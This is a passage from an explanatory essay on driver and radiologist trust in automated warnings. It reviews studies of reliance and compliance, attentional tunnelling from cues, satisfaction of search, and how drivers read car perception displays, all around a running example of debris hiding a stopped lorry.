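In some scenes, a minor warning should make her more worried. If the panel shows one alert at a time, the debris alert may be blocking the lorry alert. The debris may also be a strip of tyre from a lorry that has stopped not far ahead. She should therefore start from the rate of stopped lorries in scenes with debris, which could be much higher than the rate on ordinary motorway.

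### How people respond to warnings and to silence

Researchers distinguish two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting when the system gives a warning, as when the driver slows for the debris. Reliance is not acting or checking when it gives no warning, as when she doesn't look beyond the debris because the car hasn't warned her of anything there. The distinction goes back to Joachim Meyer's *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (2001), in which students did a visual detection task resembling the control of a production process, with the help of a warning indicator. They only partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, and kept responding to invalid ones until the end of the experiment.

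In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer later worked out how a rational user would respond. Compliance should depend only on the positive predictive value, the share of warnings that are correct, and reliance only on the negative predictive value, the share of silences that are correct. False alarms lower the first and misses lower the second. On this account, a driver annoyed by false debris chimes should pay less attention to chimes but trust silence as much as before.

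People don't fully separate reliance, which is trusting an alarm's silence, from compliance, which is responding when it sounds. In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (2006), Dixon and Wickens had pilots fly a simulated drone, search for targets and monitor four system gauges with the help of an alarm. More misses reduced only reliance, while more false alarms seemed to reduce both reliance and compliance. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (2005), Wickens, Dixon and colleagues added eye tracking and found that frequent false alarms drew pilots' gaze to the gauges and away from their other work. Neither experiment had enough statistical power to be conclusive.

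A simpler and more sensitive experiment followed in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006). Thirty-two students did a joystick tracking task while monitoring a gauge below it that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge went out of range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. One group had no aid and one had a perfect alarm. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, and a fourth group's gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

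Misses did not reduce students' compliance with the alarm. When the miss-prone alarm sounded, students responded in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as with the perfect alarm (0.41 seconds). With the false-alarm-prone alarm, they took 1.69 seconds, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They were slower than students with no alarm, who took 0.91 seconds on the corresponding trials.

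The false alarms also reduced reliance, although that alarm was never wrong when silent and its users could have ignored the gauge until it sounded. They tracked worse than the perfect-alarm group even while the alarm was silent, which suggests that they were checking the gauge anyway.

In that experiment, each faulty alarm made only one kind of error. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler used aids that made both kinds. Sixty students looked at blurred grids of digits and decided whether each contained a 3. Before each grid appeared, a red light indicated that it contained a 3, or a green light indicated that it didn't. For two of the groups, 90% of green lights were correct, but 95% of red lights were correct for one group and 75% for the other.

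Students relied on the green lights when their red lights were 95% correct, but not at all when their red lights were 75% correct, although the green lights were equally accurate in both groups. The other two groups had equally accurate red lights but green lights of differing accuracy, and compliance did not differ between them.

This is the closest experimental counterpart to the inference about the lorry, because the students judged the "nothing there" signal by the accuracy of the "something there" signal. It suggests that drivers are most likely to rely on a car's silence when its debris chimes are nearly always right. However, a green light is more explicit than silence, and half the images contained a target, which is far more often than drivers meet stopped lorries. The students also generally trusted the lights too little, since every group would have done better by simply following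 them.

It is still unclear why false alarms affect both responses. Dixon and colleagues suggest that a false alarm is obvious at once, while a miss may go unnoticed, so false alarms do more to lower trust in the system as a whole. Wiczorek and colleagues showed students a light on every trial and told them each time whether they had been right. This should have made the two errors equally obvious, but the asymmetry remained. They think people may be more afraid of missing a target than of raising a false alarm.

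Results with road scenes are mixed. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, showed licensed drivers short dashcam videos. In the first experiment, every video contained a hazard, and in the block with warnings a sound accompanied 80% of them. Drivers located hazards faster with the sound, and without it they were no slower than in a block with no warnings. Because there was always a hazard, this experiment could not test whether drivers would take silence to mean the road was clear. In the second experiment, half the videos had no hazard, and some of those had a false warning. The sound then did not help drivers detect real hazards, even in the group for which four out of five warnings were correct. The drivers only had to watch, and they located 93% of hazards correctly, so there was little room for a warning to help.

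### Why trust carries over

The driver needs calibrated trust. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. They call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trust below that level is distrust, the opposite of over-trust.

Trust that is calibrated on average is not enough when a system gives only a partial report. A driver might correctly believe that her car reports 90% of the hazards she meets but be badly wrong about how well it reports lorries, if most of those hazards are debris and cars cutting in. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for how far a person's trust distinguishes between the system's separate functions and modes. When it is low, she trusts the car as a whole, so its success with debris also raises her trust in its handling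 of lorries. Temporal specificity is how far her trust changes with conditions, such as falling when it starts to rain.

Lee and See proposed a way to describe trust, but their concept doesn't prove that drivers transfer trust from debris to lorries. The experiments with alarms and coloured lights show people carrying a judgement over from one output of a system to another. There is also reason to expect this on the road, because almost all of a driver's experience with the system comes from minor hazards.

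Consider what an uneventful scene can teach her. No lorry is there and the car reports none. That is exactly what would happen with a car that reports every lorry, and also with one that can't report any. By Bayes' rule the ratio is 1, so a thousand such scenes are no better than one for telling the two cars apart. In the example, silence from the car that can never report a lorry is still correct 98% of the time, because lorries are rare. The car that usually can report one manages 99.77% after a debris chime. No driver would feel that difference from behind the wheel. (Testers can measure predictive values directly, as they have for one lane display.)

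Meanwhile she meets debris often, and each correct chime feels like a test the car has passed. Even at the example's inflated rate of 2%, a driver has a 36% chance of meeting no stopped lorry in 50 such scenes. If she did meet one and was paying attention, she probably braked before any warning was due, so she never learned whether the car would have warned her. A careful driver can therefore go for years without seeing how the system responds to a stopped lorry.

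She can overcome this with other kinds of information. Lee and See list three bases for trust: performance (what the automation has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). The debris chimes give her information about performance, but only for debris. Knowing that the software discards radar echoes from stationary objects is information about process, and it applies directly to the lorry even if she has never encountered one. It is risky to guess the process from the performance, as she would if she reasoned that "it saw the debris, so it would have seen the lorry".

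The evidence doesn't favour the view that some drivers are just too trusting. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, called research on the psychological processes by which drivers reach calibrated trust "rather scarce".

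### A rule that needs no arithmetic

No driver does this arithmetic in the 2.4 seconds before she reaches the debris. She doesn't know the car's miss rates, and the students in the experiments departed from the rational pattern even with feedback after every trial. But the example's main result depends on one question that she can settle in advance, which is whether the car would have warned her about a lorry by now if one were there.

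She should therefore treat a warning as information about the hazard it names. She should take the lack of a warning about another hazard as evidence that it is absent only if she knows that the car reports that kind of hazard in this mode, at this speed and at this distance. Otherwise, she should watch the road as if the system were switched off. The numbers also imply that if the car fails to flag a minor hazard that she can see and that it normally reports, she should put less trust in the lack of other warnings.

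A driver who follows the rule and discards silence that was good evidence will treat a 10% chance of a lorry as a 50% chance, and will sometimes slow down unnecessarily. Following the rule also takes attention. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students who knew that their alarm missed some failures kept watching the gauge, and they accepted the alarm's silence in only 5% of the cases where it had missed one. However, they did worse at tracking than the students who had a perfect alarm.

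That is encouraging because it shows that people can put less trust in an alarm's silence once told what kind of error to expect. But their alarm missed 32 failures in 80 half-minute trials, so they were constantly reminded that it could miss one. A driver told once that her car may not report stopped vehicles could go months without such a reminder, while still hearing accurate chimes about debris.

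## Searching for what the system has not marked

A driver who draws the right conclusion from the car's silence still has to find the lorry herself, and the debris warning has already influenced where she looks. Psychologists call it cueing when a signal draws attention to a place or object by marking it. Cueing generally helps people find what is marked. It can also cause attentional tunnelling, in which the marked item holds their attention for so long that they miss something else close by, even when the mark is correct and they know the other thing matters more.

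### Tanks, soldiers and a nuclear device

Much of the evidence comes from military research on helmet-mounted displays, which lay symbols over the wearer's view of the world. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) tested eight Army personnel and eight civilians in a small room with hilly terrain displayed on its walls. Wearing glasses that imitated a helmet display, they played scouts searching for tanks, soldiers and land mines. An arrow pointed towards every tank and half the mines, but never towards a soldier. The arrow was always correct, and it turned into a gunsight symbol once the target came into view.

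In 10% of trials the terrain also contained a nuclear device, always within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. No arrow pointed to it. The instructions gave it priority over every other target, and Yeh and colleagues drew it with more contrast than the other targets so that it would stand out. The device therefore corresponds to the lorry, and the marked tank to the debris.

Participants found nearly all the tanks and soldiers. They found the nuclear device in 72% of the trials in which it was near an unmarked soldier, but in only 53% of those in which it was near a tank marked with an arrow.

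The arrow may not explain all of that difference. Tanks may draw more attention than soldiers, and every tank in the experiment had an arrow, so the results don't show how many devices participants would have missed beside an unmarked tank. Rarity also matters, since participants missed more than a quarter of the devices even when there was no arrow.

Each trial ended when the participant reported a target, so anyone who reported the tank lost the chance to find the device. The 47% therefore measures how often people stopped at the wrong target, not how often they would have missed the device if they had kept looking. A driver can keep looking after she sees the debris, although at 70 mph she will reach the lorry in less than five seconds.

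When participants did find the device, they found it sooner beside a marked tank than beside an unmarked soldier. The arrow had presumably drawn their eyes to the right part of the terrain, where some noticed the device at once and others reported the tank and moved on. If so, tunnelling can occur even when the unmarked object is close to the marked one. The driver is in the same situation, because the lorry stands in the same lane as the debris and in almost the same direction. When she looks towards the debris, the lorry is near the centre of her view, but she may still not notice it.

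Arrows can still be useful. Participants found marked mines much faster than unmarked ones, with no loss of accuracy. A designer who tested only marked targets would see a clear improvement.

### Why less reliable marks caused less tunnelling

In *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, Yeh and Wickens (2000) then had sixteen military personnel search for camouflaged targets with marks that were right either 100% or 75% of the time. The marks again helped them find expected targets and drew their attention away from unexpected ones. But the participants found more of the unexpected targets near a marked object when the marks were right only 75% of the time.

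The journal article *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001) and the dissertation *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (Yeh, 2000) describe very similar experiments in much the same words. They probably report the same data, in which case the finding rests on 16 people rather than three separate groups.

The likely explanation is that people check an unreliable mark before they accept it. A participant gains nothing by examining a marked object or comparing it with its surroundings if every mark is right, but she has to do both if one mark in four is wrong, and this makes her more likely to come across the unmarked target. She may also follow the marks less readily. Either explanation fits the alarm experiments by Dixon and colleagues, in which false alarms made students check the gauge even when the alarm was silent.

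Making a warning system worse to get this benefit would deprive its users of much of the help it gives them with marked targets. The more worrying implication is that as a carmaker removes false debris warnings, drivers have less reason to look around when they hear one, so each remaining warning may cause more tunnelling. Telling people what matters most may not prevent this. Yeh and colleagues told their participants that finding the nuclear device was the top priority, but the participants still missed nearly half of the devices beside marked tanks.

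### Later experiments

Recent attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results. Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, ran three experiments at Colorado State University, one on a wide desktop display, one with an augmented-reality headset and one in a moving virtual-reality scene. Participants searched for a routine target, which the system sometimes marked, and for a less expected target of higher priority, which it never marked. The marks sped up the search for routine targets in all three experiments, but Warden found only a trend in missed high-priority targets. Wickens, who had helped to establish the original effect, co-supervised the work.

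A separate group at Flinders University in Australia studied the question through inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view because attention is on something else. In *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness*, Nicoll (2024) built a video game in which players watched over a scene and clicked on any threat they saw. The game marked common threats in some conditions but never marked rare ones. Nicoll measured inattentional blindness as the share of rare threats that players missed.

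In the first experiment, each player met the rare threat repeatedly, with and without marks on the common ones. With the marks, players did better on common threats and slightly worse on rare ones, though the decline was again only a trend. In the second experiment, each player saw the rare threat once and played in only one condition. Players whose common threats were marked missed the rare threat more often. A third experiment repeated the second in virtual reality, and informative marks had much the same effect.

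The difference between the first two experiments may be the most useful result for drivers. A player who has already met the rare threat several times knows what it looks like and has a reason to watch for it, unlike a player who has never met it. This may explain why Yeh's participants, who met the device in one trial in ten, still found more than half of the devices even beside a marked tank, though the experiments also differed in other ways. Most drivers have never come upon an unlit lorry standing in a motorway lane, so they are closer to the players who saw the threat only once.

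Marks might also cause misses by cluttering the view. In *Head Up versus Head Down*, Yeh, Merlo and colleagues (2003) compared helmet displays, which clutter the scene, with handheld displays, which make the user look away from it. In a later review of this series, *Visual Search in Augmented Reality*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues attributed the missed targets to symbols overlaid on the scene, which made small unmarked targets harder to detect.

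Nicoll tested clutter by giving some players marks that carried no useful information. On the desktop, these players also missed the rare threat more often than players without marks. In virtual reality, the two groups did about equally well. So clutter seems to contribute to misses in some displays, but informative marks had an effect both on the desktop and in virtual reality. An icon on an instrument panel is more like the handheld display. It doesn't clutter the driver's view of the road, but she travels another 31 metres for every second she looks down at it.

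### A wrong mark and a missing mark

A system can mislead a searcher by marking the wrong object or by leaving a hazard unmarked. Carefully inspecting marked objects protects against wrong marks, but it doesn't reveal unmarked hazards and leaves less time to search for them.

Headset experiments at Colorado State show how much a correct mark helps a search and how much a wrong one hinders it. In *Visual Search in Augmented Reality*, people looked for an object built from toy blocks among 32 such objects placed around a room. They took 10.2 seconds on average without help and 4.9 seconds with an arrow that always pointed to the right object. The arrow also reduced their error rate from 18.8% to 7.3%.

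In *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) had 56 people search either without help or with an arrow, a small map or a picture of the target. For one group, the aids were wrong in 17% of trials. The arrow and the map were the most effective when they were right. When the aids were wrong, people were most likely to follow the most effective one without looking carefully at the object it marked, a tendency researchers call automation bias.

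Each of these searches had one target, so a wrong arrow also left the real target unmarked, and a participant who followed it made both a false identification and a miss. The error rate therefore can't show how people would behave when one target is correctly marked and another is unmarked. The experiment with the nuclear device can, because all its marks were correct and the display's only fault was what it left out. The difference between wrong and missing marks also matters in interpreting the 75% condition, where a higher rate of wrong marks went with fewer misses of unmarked targets.

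*Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task on Reliance* (Goh, 2005) compared ways of alerting people to a suspected item in simulated luggage screening. One aid drew a green circle round the item. Another drew a green border round the whole image, which left the screener to find the item herself. Goh expected that the circle might cause tunnelling, but people relied on it more appropriately than on the border and spent longer looking at the target when they used it.

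Participants who had used either aid then did better without it than people who had never had one, and those who had used the more reliable circle gained the most. So a precise mark can teach people what a target looks like. This probably helps only with the kinds of target the system marks. A driver whose car marks debris may get better at spotting debris but not lorries.

### Missed findings on medical scans

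Radiologists have long known a version of this problem that occurs without computers. In "satisfaction of search", a radiologist who has found one abnormality on a scan misses another. She may be satisfied with the first find and stop looking, as the name implies, or she may keep looking but fail to recognise the other abnormality when she sees it.

Eye tracking can help show why a radiologist missed an abnormality. *Errors in Visual Search*, by Li, Wolfe and Hulleman, uses a classification that Kundel and colleagues developed for radiology in 1978. A radiologist who never looks at the abnormality makes a search error. One who looks at it briefly and moves on makes a recognition error, and one who looks at it for a long time but still does not report it makes a decision error. According to reviews cited in the paper, 60% to 80% of radiologists' errors are perceptual, meaning that the radiologist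 failed to perceive the abnormality rather than misinterpreted it.

Stopping early saves a lot of effort. In the standard model of search, a person who inspects objects one at a time finds the target, on average, halfway through, but has to inspect every object to establish that there is no target, or no further target. Warden and colleagues estimated from their earlier headset study that people needed about 0.29 seconds to inspect and reject each object. At that rate, inspecting the other 31 objects in the room would take about nine seconds more than going straight to the one with the arrow. In ordinary searches, people would almost never find anything by doing this.

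Computer-aided detection software analyses a scan, such as a mammogram, and marks places that it rates as suspicious. Suppose it correctly marks a small cluster of calcium deposits but leaves a tumour elsewhere in the same breast unmarked. The radiologist might miss the tumour because the mark has drawn her attention to the calcium, which would be tunnelling. Or she might glance at the tumour and dismiss it because the software has not marked it, which would be reliance on the absence of a mark. She might also have missed it without any software.

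An experimenter could separate reliance from tunnelling by having three comparable groups of radiologists read the same scans, one without software, one with software that marked nothing, and one with software that marked only the calcium. If the group with silent software missed more tumours than the group with none, the extra misses would come from reliance. Any further increase in the third group would come from the mark on the calcium. Gaze records would help, since tunnelling should mostly produce search errors, while reliance could also make a radiologist look at the tumour and move on. The same design would work in a driving simulator, with no warning system, a silent one, and one that chimes for the debris.

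Applying the results with tanks to hospitals involves some guesswork. A radiologist has years of training, usually has more time than a scout, and can report several findings on one scan. But cancers are much rarer than the nuclear devices were, appearing in fewer than one screening mammogram in a hundred.

If the effect of reliability carries over, the newer AI readers could make tunnelling worse as they become more accurate. A radiologist whose software often marks harmless spots has to keep judging for herself, but if its marks are nearly always right, she has less reason to look beyond them. She might still miss fewer cancers overall, because the software would leave fewer unmarked. A hospital should therefore count how many cancers the software leaves unmarked and, separately, how many of those the radiologist misses. The overall detection rate could improve while the second figure got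 worse.

### Marking every possible place

Marking every item that could be a target seems to reduce misses without favouring some targets over others. Li and colleagues asked 20 students to find a letter T among Ls on a grainy background. Each display had 24 letters, and half of the displays contained a T. Each display appeared twice, once plain and once with a yellow box round every letter. The boxes showed where the letters were, but not which, if any, was a T.

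Students missed fewer Ts with the boxes, but only when the T was very faint, differing from its background by 15 levels on a grey scale of 0 to 255. They rarely missed the more visible Ts even without boxes. The eye-tracking data suggest that the boxes drew students' eyes to places they would otherwise have skipped, but didn't make them better at recognising what was there. With boxes, students looked closer to the letters and made fewer search errors on faint targets. Most of the remaining misses of faint targets seemed to be recognition errors.

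In an earlier online version, the boxes slowed people down. They made no significant difference to search time in the first eye-tracking experiment, but in the second they slowed the search for the more visible targets. *Cueing directs attention towards visual search items, rather than enhancing their processing* (Hulleman, Li and Wolfe, 2025) also reports that when there was no T to find, the boxes affected neither speed nor accuracy in either eye-tracking experiment.

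In a car, marking everything would help mainly with objects that the software has detected and then screened out, such as the stationary vehicles excluded by Ford's cruise control. The computer in these experiments could mark every letter because it had drawn them, but a car cannot mark a lorry that its sensors have missed or that its software has failed to separate from the background.

The display would then also mark many harmless stationary objects. Carmakers discard such objects to avoid braking for road signs, but an unneeded mark on a display is much less dangerous than unneeded braking, so there is less reason to discard them there. It is unclear whether drivers would benefit from so many marks, because the students searched still images for up to 20 seconds and had no other task.

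### Search procedures

The supervisor can also search the scene before seeing the system's marks, so that they cannot influence where she looks first. A radiologist can do this by reading the scan and noting her findings before switching on the software. The argument for this procedure is reasonable, but the cueing experiments did not test it, since their marks were available during the search. A radiologist who knows that the marks are coming might also search less carefully the first time. If so, her notes from the first reading would show more misses than she makes when no software is available.

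A driver cannot delay the chime, but when it sounds she can look along the lane as far as she can see before she looks down to read the icon on the panel. She loses little by doing this, because the debris is on the road ahead in any case.

A fixed scan order is meant to stop people from skipping places. The closest test in this research is a set of online experiments in which Li and colleagues moved a window across the display in a spiral. The window took the searcher past every part of the display but did not improve performance. Flashing a yellow dot at random positions did not help either. The moving window also set the searcher's pace, so a radiologist who works through the regions of a chest scan at her own speed may do better.

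A fixed order can prevent only search errors, however. Gaze records would show whether it had worked. Someone who followed the order and looked straight at the target but still missed it needs more time at each place or better training in what to look for.

Searching again after each find is the natural response to satisfaction of search. How much it helps depends on why people miss targets. To find out, Li and colleagues show the same display twice, at unpredictable points in the experiment, and count how often a person misses the target both times. If her misses are random, the chance of missing a target twice is the product of the two separate chances. With a 20% miss rate, that is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If she misses the same targets every time, the chance is still 20%, and the second search finds nothing new. If half of her misses are of each kind, the chance is about 11%.

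Li and colleagues found that misses were essentially random when letters were clearly visible, but only partly random in harder displays. A second search should therefore work well for things that are easy to see once the driver looks at them, and less well for faint ones such as an unlit lorry. She could improve her chances by changing something between searches, such as by slowing down or, if the road is clear enough, switching to full-beam headlights.

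Search time is a useful sign of whether people are looking for what the system has not marked. If a radiologist finishes a scan soon after her first find, but takes much longer over scans on which she finds nothing, she has probably stopped early. A more direct test is to compare how often she misses the same kind of abnormality when it is the only one on a scan and when there is another to find first.

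A second reader helps more than a second search by the same person, because someone else may see a faint target that the first person misses every time. Breast-screening programmes in several countries have two people read each mammogram for this reason. But if both readers see the same marks, the marks can mislead them in the same way. In the nuclear device experiment, people who saw an arrow missed 47% of the devices, and people who did not see one missed 28%. If misses were independent, two people with arrows would both miss 22% of the devices, which is only a little better than one person without an arrow. Two people without arrows would both miss about 8%.

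Two people who had seen the same arrow would probably tend to miss the same cancers, so the true figure for them would be above 22%. A hospital with two readers and one piece of software would therefore do well to hide the marks from at least one reader until she has recorded her findings. It can then count the cancers that only she found and check how many the software had left unmarked.

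## Reading a display of what the system perceives

A warning chime signals only one object. Some cars also have a perception display, which shows the objects the car has detected, either on the instrument panel or over the driver's view of the road. If the chime sounds for debris and the driver sees a dark shape beyond it, she can check whether the display shows anything there. She can learn more from this than from the lack of a second warning, provided she knows what the display leaves out.

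### What the displays draw

Most research has used bounding boxes, which are rectangles around detected objects, usually with a colour or label for the type of object. Segmentation gives more detail by assigning every pixel of the camera image to a class, such as road, vehicle or person. The display colours each class, so a lorry appears as a lorry-shaped patch. Some display researchers call these coloured patches "saliency maps", but the term normally means a heat map of the parts of an image that most affected a model's output, which engineers use to study the model.

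Other displays show the car's planned path for the next few seconds as a line or ribbon on the road. Uncertainty displays show how confident the system is, either about one object or about its driving as a whole. The simplest displays are status lights such as "lane detected". Testers can measure how accurate these lights are.

Boxes help a driver perceive what is in the scene, and a planned path helps her project what will happen next. Neither helps much with comprehension, the level of situation awareness between perception and projection. A box labelled "vehicle" looks the same around a stationary lorry as around a moving one unless the designer adds the speed.

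### Checking the lorry against the display

Suppose the car draws its planned path on the windscreen, and boxes round the objects it detects. When the chime sounds, a box appears round the debris. The driver looks past the debris, finds the dark shape, and checks whether it has a box too and where the planned path goes.

| What the driver sees | What it suggests |
| --- | --- |
| Box on the lorry; path stops short or goes round | The car has detected the lorry and planned for it |
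| Box on the lorry; path runs through it | The car has detected the lorry, but a rule or a wrong forecast has screened it out |
| No box; path runs through the lorry | The car has not sensed or not recognised the lorry |
| No box; path stops short or goes round | The display omits an object that the car is using, or the car is responding to something else, such as the debris |

If the driver can see that the shape ahead is a lorry, she should brake whatever the display shows. The display matters more when she can't make out the shape. In the worked example, the car never reports a lorry that isn't there, so a box on the display would confirm that the shape is a lorry. A missing box, like a missing warning, is evidence of a clear lane only if the car normally draws stopped lorries at that distance and in that light, so she should be slow to dismiss a hazard because the display doesn't show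 it.

A missing box is better evidence than a missing warning that the software has not recognised the lorry. A box is due as soon as the software recognises the lorry, but a warning may not be due yet when the chime sounds.

The length of the displayed path can mislead her. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested a display that drew the path three to five seconds ahead. At 70 mph, a three-second path would be about 94 metres long and end 56 metres short of the lorry, which could look like a plan to stop. A five-second path would just reach the lorry. A designer could avoid the confusion by marking a planned stop with a bar across the lane.

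Boxes can be ambiguous too. Brandt, Brandenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles*, point out that a single box round several pedestrians does not show whether the software has detected one or all of them. In the driver's view, the debris appears just below the lorry, so a loosely drawn box round the debris could seem to include the lorry.

### Why a missing box is easy to miss

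A box on the display attracts the eye because it has a colour and an edge and often appears suddenly. If the system shows no box for a lorry, the driver can notice the omission only after she has seen the lorry herself, so the missing box can't alert her to it.

Ordinary visual search has a similar, well-known asymmetry. People quickly find a Q among Os, because only the Q has a tail, but they take longer to find an O among Qs. An unmarked lorry among marked cars is like the O among Qs.

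The driver also has to compare the display with the road one object at a time. If checking whether a vehicle has a box took as long as rejecting an object did in the headset searches by Warden and colleagues, checking ten vehicles would take nearly three seconds, and the car would travel about 90 metres in that time. If the display is on the instrument panel, the driver also has to look down and match the drawing to the scene from memory.

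When a display doesn't put a box around an object, the omission is usually harmless. A car's display may not mark signs, barriers or distant vehicles, so the driver constantly sees unmarked objects and gets used to them. The boxes that do appear draw the driver's attention and can cause attentional tunnelling, in which the driver focuses on the marked objects and neglects others.

A planned path that runs into the lorry should be easier to notice than a missing box, because the path is visible on the display and leads the driver's eye along the lane. But the driver still has to recognise that there is something at the end of it.

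### When the display and the planner differ

A box on the display shows at most that some part of the system has detected an object. The part that controls braking may still not respond to it. Ford's cruise control, for example, does not respond to stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph. A display that drew everything the sensors detected could put an accurate box round a stationary lorry while the cruise control drove the car towards it without slowing.

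The display's software can introduce other differences. Boxes may flicker if it draws every faint detection, or appear late if it waits for a confident one. Smoothing the flicker can leave a box on the screen after the car has lost track of the object. Designers also omit objects to reduce clutter, so the car may be responding to something the display doesn't show. Some systems use a neural network that computes steering and speed from camera images without first producing a list of objects. Any boxes then come from a separate output, which makes them weaker evidence of what the car is responding to.

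A display can also match the rest of the system exactly and still be wrong about the world, as the map on the Royal Majesty was.

Carmakers could reduce the confusion by using a different style for objects that the car will not respond to, such as a grey box for a vehicle that the cruise control excludes. The manual could also state which functions use the objects on the display. Without that information, the driver should take a box to mean only that the car has detected an object, not that it will brake.

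### Six silent failures in a simulator

Wang and colleagues tested displays of boxes and planned paths during silent failures. In a motion simulator, 48 drivers aged 23 to 42 supervised an SAE Level 2 car on a loop through a virtual town. One group of twelve had no display. The other three groups of twelve saw boxes, a planned path, or both on a simulated head-up display, which lays images over the view of the road. The boxes were yellow for signs and traffic lights, blue for pedestrians, and red for vehicles and obstacles. The path was a green line with a shaded area showing the car's stopping margin. Half of each group drove by day and half at night.

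Each driver met six silent failures, in which no alarm sounded. In three, the hazard was in plain view, such as roadworks or a parked car that pulled out. In the other three, the hazard was hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind an advertising board. Depending on the group, the display omitted the hazard's box, drew the path through the hazard, or did both.

The experimenters drove and recorded the route beforehand and scripted the failures, so the drivers were not using a real perception system. Every driver had one practice failure. A driver counted as taking over if she turned the wheel more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way down. After each event, drivers rated their situation awareness, their trust and how safe they had felt.

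Drivers shown boxes alone rated their awareness 0.61 points higher than drivers with no display and 0.45 points higher than drivers shown both boxes and path, perhaps because the combined display was too cluttered. Awareness ratings ranged from 2.3 to 7. Compared with no display, trust was 15.5 points higher with the path alone and 20.8 points higher with both, on a scale where scores ranged from 0 to 91. Boxes alone did not raise trust significantly.

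Surprisingly, the path raised trust, although drivers gave their ratings just after failures in which the path could run straight into a hazard. Some may have trusted the car more because they could see what it was about to do, which would be reasonable. Others may have found a smooth green line reassuring. The ratings can't distinguish between these explanations.

Drivers took over successfully in 186 of the 218 events in the analysis, or about 85%. The analysis covers only about three-quarters of the 288 events expected from 48 drivers with six events each. The type of display had no significant direct effect on success, but Wang and colleagues estimate that the experiment had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so this is weak evidence that the displays don't help. Other conditions mattered far more. In the statistical model, the odds of a successful takeover were about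 nine times higher when the hazard was in plain view than when it was hidden at first, and about fifteen times higher by day than at night.

The study then used path analysis to separate the part of each display's effect that came through rated awareness from the rest. All three displays were associated with higher awareness, and higher awareness was associated with more successful takeovers. Only boxes had a significant effect through awareness on how early drivers took over.

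Boxes had an effect of 0.43 on takeover success through awareness, on the model's scale, and almost no remaining effect. The path alone had an effect of 0.33 through awareness and a remaining effect of -0.34, which add up to about zero. The negative effect was not significant, but these results give no reason to think that the path alone improved takeovers.

Awareness may not have caused the successful takeovers. Drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they knew how it had ended, so a driver who had just braked in time might well have rated hers higher because she had succeeded. Assigning displays at random doesn't remove this problem, because researchers can't randomly assign awareness itself. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings.

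The paper is also inconsistent about awareness at night. Awareness is 0.25 points lower at night than by day in the results section and its table of comparisons, but higher in the discussion and conclusion, where the difference is called a "night-time vigilance effect". The lower figure is more credible because it comes directly from the analysis. Muscle sensors did show that drivers were more likely to prepare to act at night, so they may have been readier to intervene without being more aware of the scene.

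A driver on a motorway would probably benefit less than these ratings suggest. The hazards in the simulator, or the objects that hid them, were visible for 8 to 15 seconds, while the driver in the running example is less than five seconds from the lorry. Drivers in the experiment also met seven failures in one session, including one in practice, so they had good reason to look for missing boxes. The measures did not show whether they noticed a missing box or just saw the hazard on the road.

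### Earlier displays and remote assistants

Colley, Eder, Rixen and Rukzio had already tested segmentation in *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization* (2021). According to the review of earlier work in *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026), overlaying segmentation on the view of the road raised awareness without changing trust or cognitive load. The review also cites a comparison in which showing the car's planned path raised trust, as in the simulator experiment, while showing the predicted paths of other road users increased cognitive load.

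Brandt and colleagues found no such benefit for remote assistants, who help automated vehicles from a distance when they get stuck. In an online study, 114 people took the assistant's role and watched seven videos in which a vehicle stopped at an obstruction. One group saw plain video. The others saw vehicles and pedestrians marked with boxes, coloured patches (which the paper calls saliency maps), or both.

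The average score for understanding and predicting the system was 3.13 out of 5 without marks, 3.18 with boxes, 3.17 with patches and 3.08 with both. The groups did not differ significantly in this score, in trust, or in situation awareness in any of the seven videos. Complacency differed slightly overall, but no two groups differed significantly. The discussion describes the group with patches as the least complacent, but that group had the highest average complacency score, so this result is hard to interpret.

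The study has little bearing on missing boxes, because participants saw what Brandt and colleagues call a "perfect" system. They were members of the public, not trained assistants, and only had to watch. They could probably see most pedestrians and vehicles without help, in which case the marks added little. Brandt and colleagues cite another study in which visual aids did improve remote assistants' awareness in fog and rain. A test directly relevant to the lorry would use fog and rain and leave some hazards unmarked.

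### Showing how sure the system is

An uncertainty display could help a driver interpret the car's silence. In the worked example, the probability of an unreported lorry is 0.10% if she knows the car's perception is good, and about 1.6% if she knows it is degraded. This is a much larger difference than the debris chime made.

An early display by Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) used a stylised face and gesture to show whether the system was uncertain. Kunze (2019), in *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, criticised it for having only two states and tested a display with finer steps. Kunze's display showed a heartbeat on the instrument panel that sped up from 50 to 140 beats a minute as fog thickened, and the whole panel turned red for half a second at each increase.

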